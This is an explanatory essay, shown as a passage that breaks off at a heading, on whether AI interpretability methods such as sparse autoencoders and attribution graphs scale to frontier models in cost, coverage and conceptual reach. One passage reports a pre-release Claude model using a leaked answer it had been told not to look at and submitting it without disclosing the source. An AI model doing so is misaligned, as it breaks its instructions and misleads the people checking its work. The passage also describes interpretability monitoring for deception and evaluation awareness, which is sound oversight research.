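# Engineering scale and conceptual reach in claims that AI interpretability scales

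## How interpretability methods work, and two senses in which they might scale

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until it performs well, so nobody writes down the rules by which a language model translates a sentence. Researchers can inspect every arithmetic step, but how the network works as a whole remains obscure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposals.

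When people say that interpretability scales, they can mean either that its methods run on the largest models at an acceptable cost, or that those methods would still produce understanding if a model used concepts that no human has. People can easily confuse evidence for one claim with evidence for the other, and seeing why requires some knowledge of the methods.

### Activations, neurons and directions

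A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers transform these lists, and the last layer predicts the next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. A neuron is a unit that computes one activation by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each token, and one can picture this list as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

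Researchers can access these numbers without difficulty. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, written for lay readers, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that, unlike neuroscientists studying brains, researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

Some neurons respond to a single concept, while others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds in an image-recognition network. Some of its neurons respond to curves at one particular orientation, but another responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite that neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of them. *Towards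 Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

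Researchers therefore look at directions instead. A direction is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, and a feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a program represents words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near the numbers for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and the strength of a concept as distance along its direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes an exception, in which language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction captures.

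### Superposition

The leading explanation for why directions fail to line up with neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks do this and explained what makes it possible. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions causes interference, because one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. A network can tolerate this if its features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs and so seldom interferes with the others.

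The smallest case of superposition has two features and one neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a version in which one feature pushes the activation to +1 and the other to −1. A positive activation then indicates the first feature and a negative one the second, and this reading fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, they occur together in one out of ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in each feature. A purely linear readout cannot cut off the negative or the positive side, so it never accounts for more than 50 per cent, however rare the features are. The survey also fits three features into two dimensions by setting them 120 degrees apart. A ReLU readout recovers any one of them exactly,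 but if all three are equally active they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though people often speak as if they did. If two features are at right angles and both are rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles and rotating them back undoes the mixture. Bricken and colleagues also found networks in which a neuron represented several features simply because that gave better predictions than representing one well and ignoring the rest. The superposition hypothesis remains open to dispute for large models, and Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

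### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold features in superposition, researchers face an awkward problem, since they know neither the directions nor which of them are active on a given input. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most widely known tool for estimating both. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength *f* for each feature in a large set. Its decoder tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector *b*:

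x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The full set of features that the autoencoder has learned is its dictionary. It has to be larger than the number of neurons if it is to undo superposition, and Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. With more features than neurons, any activation vector has endlessly many possible recipes. Sparsity is what makes the search sensible: among all the recipes, training favours those with few ingredients. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, do this by minimising a loss with two parts, which for directions of length 1 comes to

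loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

averaged over the training data. The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every unit of feature strength, and λ sets the price.

In a toy example with four neurons and six features, suppose the activations are x = (3.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) and *b* is zero. The encoder here measures how well *x* matches each direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then subtracts 1 and applies ReLU.

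| Feature | Direction | Match with x | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.0 | 0 |

Two features are active. The decoder adds 2.1 times the direction of feature 1 to 2.0 times the direction of feature 5 and gets (3.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0), which differs from *x* only in the second activation, by 0.1. The squared error is 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.1 = 0.41, for a loss of 0.42. Features 1 to 4 could have rebuilt *x* perfectly, at strengths of 3.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, but the penalty would then have been 0.60. The slightly inexact reconstruction from two features therefore has the lower loss. If λ fell below about 0.005, the exact reconstruction from four features would have the lower loss instead, and the data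 don't determine which λ is right. The example also shows why reading single neurons is misleading. The first neuron's activation of 3.1 combines 2.1 from feature 1 and 1.0 from feature 5.

In a real autoencoder, training sets the directions and the encoder's weights. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors. They avoided stronger algorithms for the same problem partly because those might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE is roughly as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

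### Circuits, and how to test them

Identifying features shows what a network represents at some point in its processing. Researchers look for circuits to learn how the network gets from one point to the next. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carries out an identifiable computation. In the image network that Olah and colleagues studied, a car detector combines features for wheels and windows, and a dog-head detector combines those for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

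Attribution is the calculation of how much each earlier part of a model contributed to a later one. In the simplest case, this is a multiplication. If a wheel feature has an activation of 2.0 and connects to the car feature with a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.0. Language models have too many nonlinear steps for this to work directly, so researchers first build what *WASD* (2026) describes as a replacement model, a copy in which more interpretable components replace some of the original ones. These components are often transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a block of the network does to its input instead of only reconstructing activations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers then hold the remaining nonlinear parts, such as the attention patterns that move information between tokens, at the values they took on one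 particular prompt. This makes the model linear around that prompt, so each feature's contribution to a later feature is again its activation times a weight. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active features and possible outputs. After the researchers delete the negligible connections, people interpret the remaining graph and propose a circuit.

That proposal rests on a simplified copy of the model, so it needs to be checked by intervening on the original. Bereska and Gavves explain the standard form of intervention, activation patching, using a model that completes a sentence about where a monument stands. Researchers run the model on the sentence about the Colosseum, where the answer is Rome, and store the activations. They then run it on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, where the answer is Paris. Finally, they run the Eiffel Tower sentence again,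 but overwrite one chosen activation with its stored value from the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to Rome, that activation carries information about the location.

Copying an activation from the working run into the altered one tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If a network has two redundant routes to an answer, each can be sufficient even though neither is necessary. Patching also can't detect what the two prompts have in common. Sharkey and colleagues note that, for a similar pair of prompts, it can locate what separates Rome from Paris but not the fact that the answer is a city. Each intervention requires a run of the model, so researchers with very many features to test use faster approximations.

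Shi and colleagues distinguish six things that "the model has a feature for X" can mean. The weakest is that some readout of X does better than chance. The next three are that the readout is accurate, that the method has recovered the direction itself, and that the model still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The two strongest are that changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed mechanism, and that the account predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the next.

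### Automated interpretation

The features in a dictionary have no labels, and a dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to annotate by hand. In automated interpretation, a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. A model then receives only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on various passages. The description scores higher the closer these predictions are to the real activations. Templeton and colleagues also used a simpler check, in which Claude 3 Opus rated, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a feature fitted its description. Such scores test whether a description matches when a feature is active, but measuring the feature's effects requires interventions. The scores also need careful interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues note that strongly activating examples yield plausible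 descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions, and that an interpreter may project familiar concepts onto a model that is using unfamiliar ones.

### Two questions, and a third between them

Engineering scale concerns whether a method can run on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, with an acceptable amount of compute, storage and labour. Bricken and colleagues worked on a single-layer network, and Anthropic wrote at the time that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Templeton and colleagues then trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. Large dictionaries are expensive to train, but a larger budget can cover the expense and a better algorithm can reduce it.

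Conceptual reach is a method's ability to make concepts outside the human ontology understandable to the people who use it. An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to represent the world, and a machine-only concept is one that a model uses and no human has. Interpretability researchers have long recognised that such concepts might exist. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to define features as properties that humans understand, because AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might discover an important chemical structure that people would not at first recognise. Bereska and Gavves prefer a definition that does not refer to humans.

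Unfamiliar concepts vary in difficulty, and some are easy to explain. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. Nobody had predicted these neurons, and they puzzled the researchers for a while, but they turned out to be a sensible way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A reader can learn the concept from two sentences. This is a real but modest success, because the explanation used only familiar ideas.

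To see how the two questions differ, suppose that every book in a library is in a language nobody can read. A team builds a machine that photographs a page a second for a fraction of a cent, and within a few years it has scanned every book. Software sorts the symbols, counts them and records which ones tend to occur together. The engineering has worked, and a library ten times the size would need only ten times as many machines. But no one on the team can say what a single page is about, and a faster scanner would not help them.

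Unlike the library team, researchers who study a network can intervene and see a feature's effects as well as its occurrences. They can often use records of both to name the feature if it stands for a concept people already have. If people lack the concept, the same records might allow good predictions of when the feature is active and what it does to the output, without anyone knowing what it stands for.

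A third question, which falls between these two, is coverage, the share of a model's computation that the found features or circuits account for. A team could understand every feature it had found and still know nothing about the rest of the computation. Bricken and colleagues made coverage one of their conditions for a useful decomposition, alongside being able to interpret what activates each feature and what each feature affects. Researchers measure coverage in several ways, such as the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, or the share of influence in an attribution graph that runs through features rather than through the unexplained remainder. Shi and colleagues warn that these figures can't be compared on a common scale.

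Low coverage is hard to interpret. The dictionary may be too small, which is a matter of engineering scale, or part of the computation may not consist of sparse directions at all, in which case a larger dictionary of the same kind may still miss it. High coverage does not settle the question of conceptual reach, because the autoencoder's loss measures errors and feature strengths, and a feature nobody can understand lowers it just as well as one with an obvious name.

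## Engineering scale: the cost of running these methods on frontier-sized models

To build a dictionary of features for a large model, a team first runs the model on billions of tokens and collects the activations, which it usually has to store. It then trains the dictionary. The compute needed for training depends on the number of features, the number of training steps and the width of the layer, which is the number of activations the layer produces for each token. The team has to repeat much of this work to cover more layers, and a person or a model has to label the features. Investigating how the model reached a particular answer takes additional work for each prompt.

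Engineering scale depends on all of these requirements. They grow at different rates, so a method can easily meet one of them on a frontier model and still be impractical because of another.

### One layer of a large model

The largest dictionary for Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023 had 131,072 features for 512 neurons. An autoencoder stores each feature twice, once in the encoder and once in the decoder, so the number of parameters, leaving out some small constant terms, is

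2 × features × width

which comes to about 134 million for that dictionary. A laptop can hold that many. The worry at the time, as Templeton and colleagues recall it, was that the method might not scale feasibly to the best models.

Their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024, had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's width, so nobody outside the company can work out the parameter counts, but an illustrative width gives an idea of the size. If the layer were 12,288 wide, the largest dictionary would have

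2 × 33,554,432 × 12,288 ≈ 825 billion

parameters, roughly 6,000 times as many as in 2023, and all for a single layer. At two bytes each, they would fill more than 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece before training even began.

Templeton and colleagues reduced the compute they needed by studying the residual stream (the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to), which is narrower than the blocks that contain the model's neurons. They took activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

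At this size, finding good settings by trial and error takes too much compute. Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of steps, so a team with a fixed amount can train a large dictionary briefly or a smaller one for longer. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations at small amounts of compute and recorded the best result at each. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose how long to train the largest dictionary and how much to change its weights at each step. Developers plan the training of language models in much the same way.

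The procedure minimises the loss. Templeton and colleagues had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they acknowledged that they had little confidence that this loss was the best thing to minimise.

Much of the budget also went on dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as those never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the dead features may have stood for very rare things that didn't come up in the sample.

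OpenAI had mostly fixed the problem of dead features by June 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. In their tests, up to 90 per cent of features died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started each feature's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder weights, and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The extra loss increased the compute needed for training by only about 10 per cent.

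| Model | Features in dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The dictionary for GPT-4 was half the size of the largest one for Sonnet but had more live features. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but both teams used the same 10-million-token test to decide which features were live.

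Gao and colleagues also replaced the sparsity penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the *k* features with the largest values on each token and sets the others to zero. In the toy example with six features, a rule with *k* = 2 would keep features 1 and 5, whose matches with *x* are the largest, and the loss would be the squared error alone. Researchers no longer have to search for a good value of λ, because they choose the number of active features directly. The rule also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which weakens every feature, including those that really are present. But every token has to use exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated it is, and Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal.

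The rest of the work was closer to ordinary systems engineering. The team split the largest autoencoder into 512 parts to run on separate processors. They also wrote software that skips multiplication by zero, which helps because nearly all of the 16 million features are inactive. A training step involves about six large matrix operations, and only the one that checks the activations against every feature has to run in full, so skipping zeros can reduce the computation by a factor approaching six. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

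### What a better dictionary costs

Gao and colleagues measured how much training a dictionary needs before it stops improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. The compute needed to process each token is roughly proportional to the number of features, so total compute grows as the number of features to the power 1.65. Doubling the size of a dictionary therefore takes about 3.1 times as much compute, and making it ten times larger takes about 45 times as much. The team did not have enough compute to train its own 16-million-feature dictionary until it stopped improving. Gao and colleagues also expect the 0.65 exponent to stop holding eventually, because each feature in a growing dictionary would have fewer tokens to learn from. Very large dictionaries would then need even more compute than the formula implies.

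Teams can stop earlier, and usually do. The conference version of the paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), has a formula for the error that a given budget can reach:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of what OpenAI used for pretraining, the main stage of GPT-4's training. Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the formula gives an error of about 0.24. A hundred times more compute lowers it to 0.19. If the formula held that far, using as much compute on the dictionary as on pretraining GPT-4 would still leave an error of about 0.15, and no amount of compute would bring it below 0.09.

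Training a useful dictionary takes little compute compared with training the model it describes, but adding more compute improves the dictionary only slightly. This gets worse as models grow. Gao and colleagues found that, across a series of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. How much the remaining error matters is a question about coverage.

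### Collecting the activations

Before any of this training can start, a team needs to collect activations from the model, and frontier models now have more than a trillion parameters. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, describes this step in unusual detail in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Its engineers wanted activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for 3 billion tokens of text. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken about a year.

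Companies that offer models to the public have software that runs them much faster by merging text from unrelated requests, cutting long documents into pieces and spreading the model over several GPUs. As a result, it is not obvious which token produced a given activation. Goodfire modified one such program to copy activations into a spare area of GPU memory while the model carries on computing. A separate process then moves the copies to disk and matches each one to its document and token. The engineers also saved time by running the model only on existing text, because it can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one.

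Throughput reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, and ten such machines finished the job in six hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, those 480 or so GPU-hours would cost about $1,400, which is very little by the standards of frontier AI. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

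Activations from one layer for three billion tokens took up 33 terabytes after compression. At the same rate, activations for the same tokens from every layer of a 60-layer model would need about 2 petabytes. OpenAI used more than ten times as many tokens for GPT-4.

### Every layer

A dictionary for one layer covers only one point in the model's computation. To follow a computation from beginning to end, researchers need features throughout the model. For a model with the illustrative width of 12,288 and a hundred layers, giving every layer a dictionary the size of Sonnet's largest would take more than 80 trillion parameters in total. Nobody has published anything on that scale. The public attempts to cover every layer have used smaller models and much smaller dictionaries.

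Google DeepMind made the best-documented attempts. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small open models. Producing it took about 15 per cent as much compute as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 20 pebibytes of saved activations (Google DeepMind, 2024). That compute trained many autoencoders, of various sizes and for more than one model, so covering one model once would take less. But it shows that a comprehensive set can require far more than the small fraction of training compute that suffices for a single layer. If a frontier developer had to devote a similar share of its training budget to this work, interpretability would become one of its larger research expenses.

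*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025, covered every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained at three places in each layer. Google DeepMind (2025) put the storage at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times that of the first Gemma Scope, and the total number of trained parameters at over a trillion.

The team saved resources by limiting the size of most dictionaries. It trained one with about 16,000 features and one with about 256,000 for every layer, but trained dictionaries with a million features for only four layers of each model, and only on the residual stream. Sonnet's largest dictionary had more than 30 times as many features as these, and Kimi K2 Thinking has about 37 times as many parameters as the largest Gemma 3 model. Published work has covered many layers of small models and trained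 very large dictionaries on a few layers of large ones, so the cost of training very large dictionaries on many layers of a large model can only be extrapolated.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The simplest way to trace circuits is to train one transcoder for each layer. But if a feature appears early in the model and stays relevant, each later transcoder tends to learn it again. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes how this leaves an attribution graph with several copies of a single computation.

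Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder to avoid the duplication. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of the neurons in that layer and in all later ones. The reconstruction of the output *y* at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over that layer and everything before it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

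where a(1) is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) is the table of weights by which those features write to layer ℓ. The price of this is in the tables. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a model with 17 layers needs 17 of them. A cross-layer transcoder needs one for every pair of an earlier or equal layer and a later one, which makes 153. For 60 layers the numbers are 60 and 1,830.

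Ameisen and colleagues still considered the cross-layer version at least as efficient, because it needs far fewer features overall to perform equally well. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic then regarded as a frontier model. Training the largest took about 16 billion tokens.

They did not publish what this cost, but they estimated costs for two open models. For the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a run with 2 million features and a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on an H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. For the nine-billion-parameter version, a run with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. At $3 an hour, the runs would cost about $630 and $11,500. The second run would cost about 18 times as much for a model four and a half times larger, mostly because it uses more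 features and more tokens.

The same figures give a rough guess for Haiku. Its largest transcoder had six times as many features as the bigger Gemma run and was trained on over five times as many tokens. If each feature took as much compute per token as it does in Gemma 2 9B, the total would be around 120,000 GPU-hours, or somewhat under $400,000. The true figure could be much higher or lower, depending on Haiku's actual dimensions. That would be a serious expense for a university but a small one for a company that trains frontier models.

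Better software has since reduced some of the compute these methods need. McDougall and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's method for skipping inactive features, which made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also started training their multi-layer dictionaries from already trained single-layer ones. But the number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers, and they had to split the weights across many devices. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

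Researchers outside the large companies mostly depend on what others release. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) gave them code for building attribution graphs on open models, but the code is of little use without a trained transcoder. In October 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* noted that there seemed to be no public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, two widely used models of modest size. In March 2026, *CLT-Forge* introduced a library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale. That August, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* still described the training as requiring a lot of compute, and took the scarcity of cross-layer transcoders as a sign of how hard they are to train at scale. In November, *Cross-Layer TopK* proposed a way to distribute active features among layers as needed.

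### The price of one prompt

A team can use the same transcoder on any number of prompts, but each attribution graph takes additional compute and human work.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an acronym. They gave the model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". To trace how it did this, they ran the model on the prompt and recorded which features were active, on the order of a hundred per token. They then froze the attention patterns. Because the transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly, they also inserted error nodes, which are themselves unexplained but supply whatever is missing at each point so that the simplified copy's output matches the original's.

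The next step is to calculate the connections. A backward pass through the model, starting from the output or from an active feature, measures how strongly every earlier feature contributed to it. This takes about one pass per active feature. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token would need roughly 2,000 passes. A 2,000-token prompt would need 200,000, and each pass would also cover a longer text. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues save compute by starting at the output and following only the most influential features.

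Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. An algorithm removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts nodes by a factor of 10 and connections by 500, while keeping about 80 per cent of the influence. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

A researcher then has to look at the texts that activate each feature, decide what the feature stands for and group similar features by hand. In the acronym example, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the first letter of each word, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". Finally, the researcher tests the proposed circuit by intervening on some of these groups in the original model.

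In a summary for general readers, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand short prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Modern models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic acknowledged that tracing those would require improving both the method and how people make sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI. There has been little sign since then that the method can do without human analysis. In February 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

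Faster chips speed up the backward passes, but they don't reduce the time a person needs to read the graph. I expect this reading time to matter most as prompts get longer.

### Handing the labour to models

At one minute per feature, a person would need about a hundred years of full-time work to label the 12 million live features in Sonnet's largest dictionary. Using a language model instead would cost $120,000, assuming a price of one cent per feature, and that cost should fall as models get cheaper.

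The cost of checking the labels is harder to reduce. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" earns a high score under a common scoring method because the feature is active on some instances of the word, and the method gives little weight to the instances where it isn't. To catch this mistake, a scorer has to test the description on many texts where the feature should be inactive, which Gao and colleagues found extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. They instead used a much cheaper method that can express only simple word patterns. They also found that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. McDougall and colleagues used a different test, in which a model reads a description and then tries to sort passages into those that activate the feature and those that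 don't.

By 2026 Anthropic was using such tools on its strongest models before release. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing published that April, describes several investigations that combined SAE features with steering and an activation verbalizer, a tool that summarises activations in ordinary language. In one, an early version of the model was told not to look at certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggested an accident. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating became strongly active, and the model submitted the leaked number without disclosing its source.

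Other parts of the work were done in bulk. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to 465 transcripts (about 2,700 turns) of the model being used for programming inside the company, and used automated grading to look for hints that the model thought it was being tested. The grading found such hints in seven turns. *Section 4b*, from an independent summary of the card, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and used SAE features to monitor for signs of deception and similar problems. People have to design these checks and investigate the alarms, but nobody has to read every transcript. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same kind of analysis.

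These are frontier models, so the engineering works well enough to be part of a developer's routine. But the methods the developer runs on them are more limited than the word "interpretability" may suggest. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the same summary, the features for Mythos Preview came from an autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder can show that a feature related to cheating was active at a certain moment but, unlike an attribution graph, it does not try to trace the steps that led there.

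I think the engineering question is settled for single-layer dictionaries. Teams have trained them on models with a trillion parameters, and the published costs are small compared with the cost of the models. For dictionaries and transcoders that span every layer of the largest models, the obstacles so far are mostly memory, storage and compute, which a sufficiently motivated developer could buy. Hardware alone doesn't reduce the hours that people spend on each attribution graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) concedes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", and presents a method that turns activations directly into text. How much of a long chain of reasoning anyone can trace will depend on whether models can take over the reading as well as the labelling.

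## Coverage and faithfulness: how much of a large model the found parts explain

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when Templeton and colleagues asked it to, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live features. The dictionary lacked features for the rest, and because a London borough is a familiar idea, the limits of human understanding don't explain the gap.

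That is a failure of coverage. An explanation can also fail on faithfulness, if it fits the model's outputs but describes something the model doesn't do. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives the right answer, 95, but the attribution graph showed two parallel routes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

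### Variance explained

The most common measure of coverage compares a dictionary's reconstructions with the real activations:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector, Σ sums over many tokens, and *x* and x̂ are again an activation vector and its reconstruction. A dictionary that always produced the average would score zero, and a perfect one 100 per cent. All three dictionaries for Sonnet scored at least 65 per cent, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token, so up to 35 per cent of the variance in that layer remained unexplained. For the GPT-4 dictionaries, the minimum of 0.09 in Gao and colleagues' formula corresponds to a maximum score of 91 per cent.

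The measure weights variation by size, regardless of importance. Suppose 99 per cent of the variance in a layer comes from a direction that tracks text length, and 1 per cent from a direction that tracks whether the user is asking for something dangerous. A dictionary that reproduces only the length direction scores 99 per cent, but a monitor that relies on it will miss every dangerous request. The score can also understate how much of the important variation a dictionary captures, since some of the missing 35 per cent in Sonnet may be variation that later layers do not use.

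Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. On the usual summary measures, the results can look a lot like those for trained models, so a good score doesn't prove that there was much to find.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A more direct test is to check how well the model works when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Researchers run the model on ordinary text with this replacement, leave the later layers unchanged, and measure the language model's own loss, which is low when it predicts the next token well. If the dictionary has missed something the predictions depend on, the loss rises.

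Many papers have reported the result as the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L₁ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and L₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Setting them to zero makes L₀ very high, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Suppose that L is 2.0, L₁ is 2.24 and L₀ is 10. The dictionary has then recovered 7.76 / 8, or 97 per cent, of the loss. Early studies found that ten times as much training compute lowered a language model's loss by roughly 11 per cent. At that rate, the unrecovered 3 per cent, which is the increase from 2.0 to 2.24, is about what one would expect from training the model with a tenth of the compute.

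Gao and colleagues reported that, with their 16-million-feature dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its pretraining compute. This loss was not unusual at the time. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries then available usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao replied that he basically agreed, and that measuring recovery against zeroed activations gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also agreed, but added that the conversion to compute is difficult because researchers rarely have the right scaling curve for a model.

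A dictionary can lack many rare concepts and barely raise the average loss, because each one improves predictions on only a few tokens. The figure of a tenth of the compute therefore doesn't measure the share of features found. Bushnaq suggested that a dictionary with only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. All these figures are for one dictionary at one layer. Researchers who want to study circuits need dictionaries at many layers, and the errors can build up from one to the next.

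### Concepts without a feature

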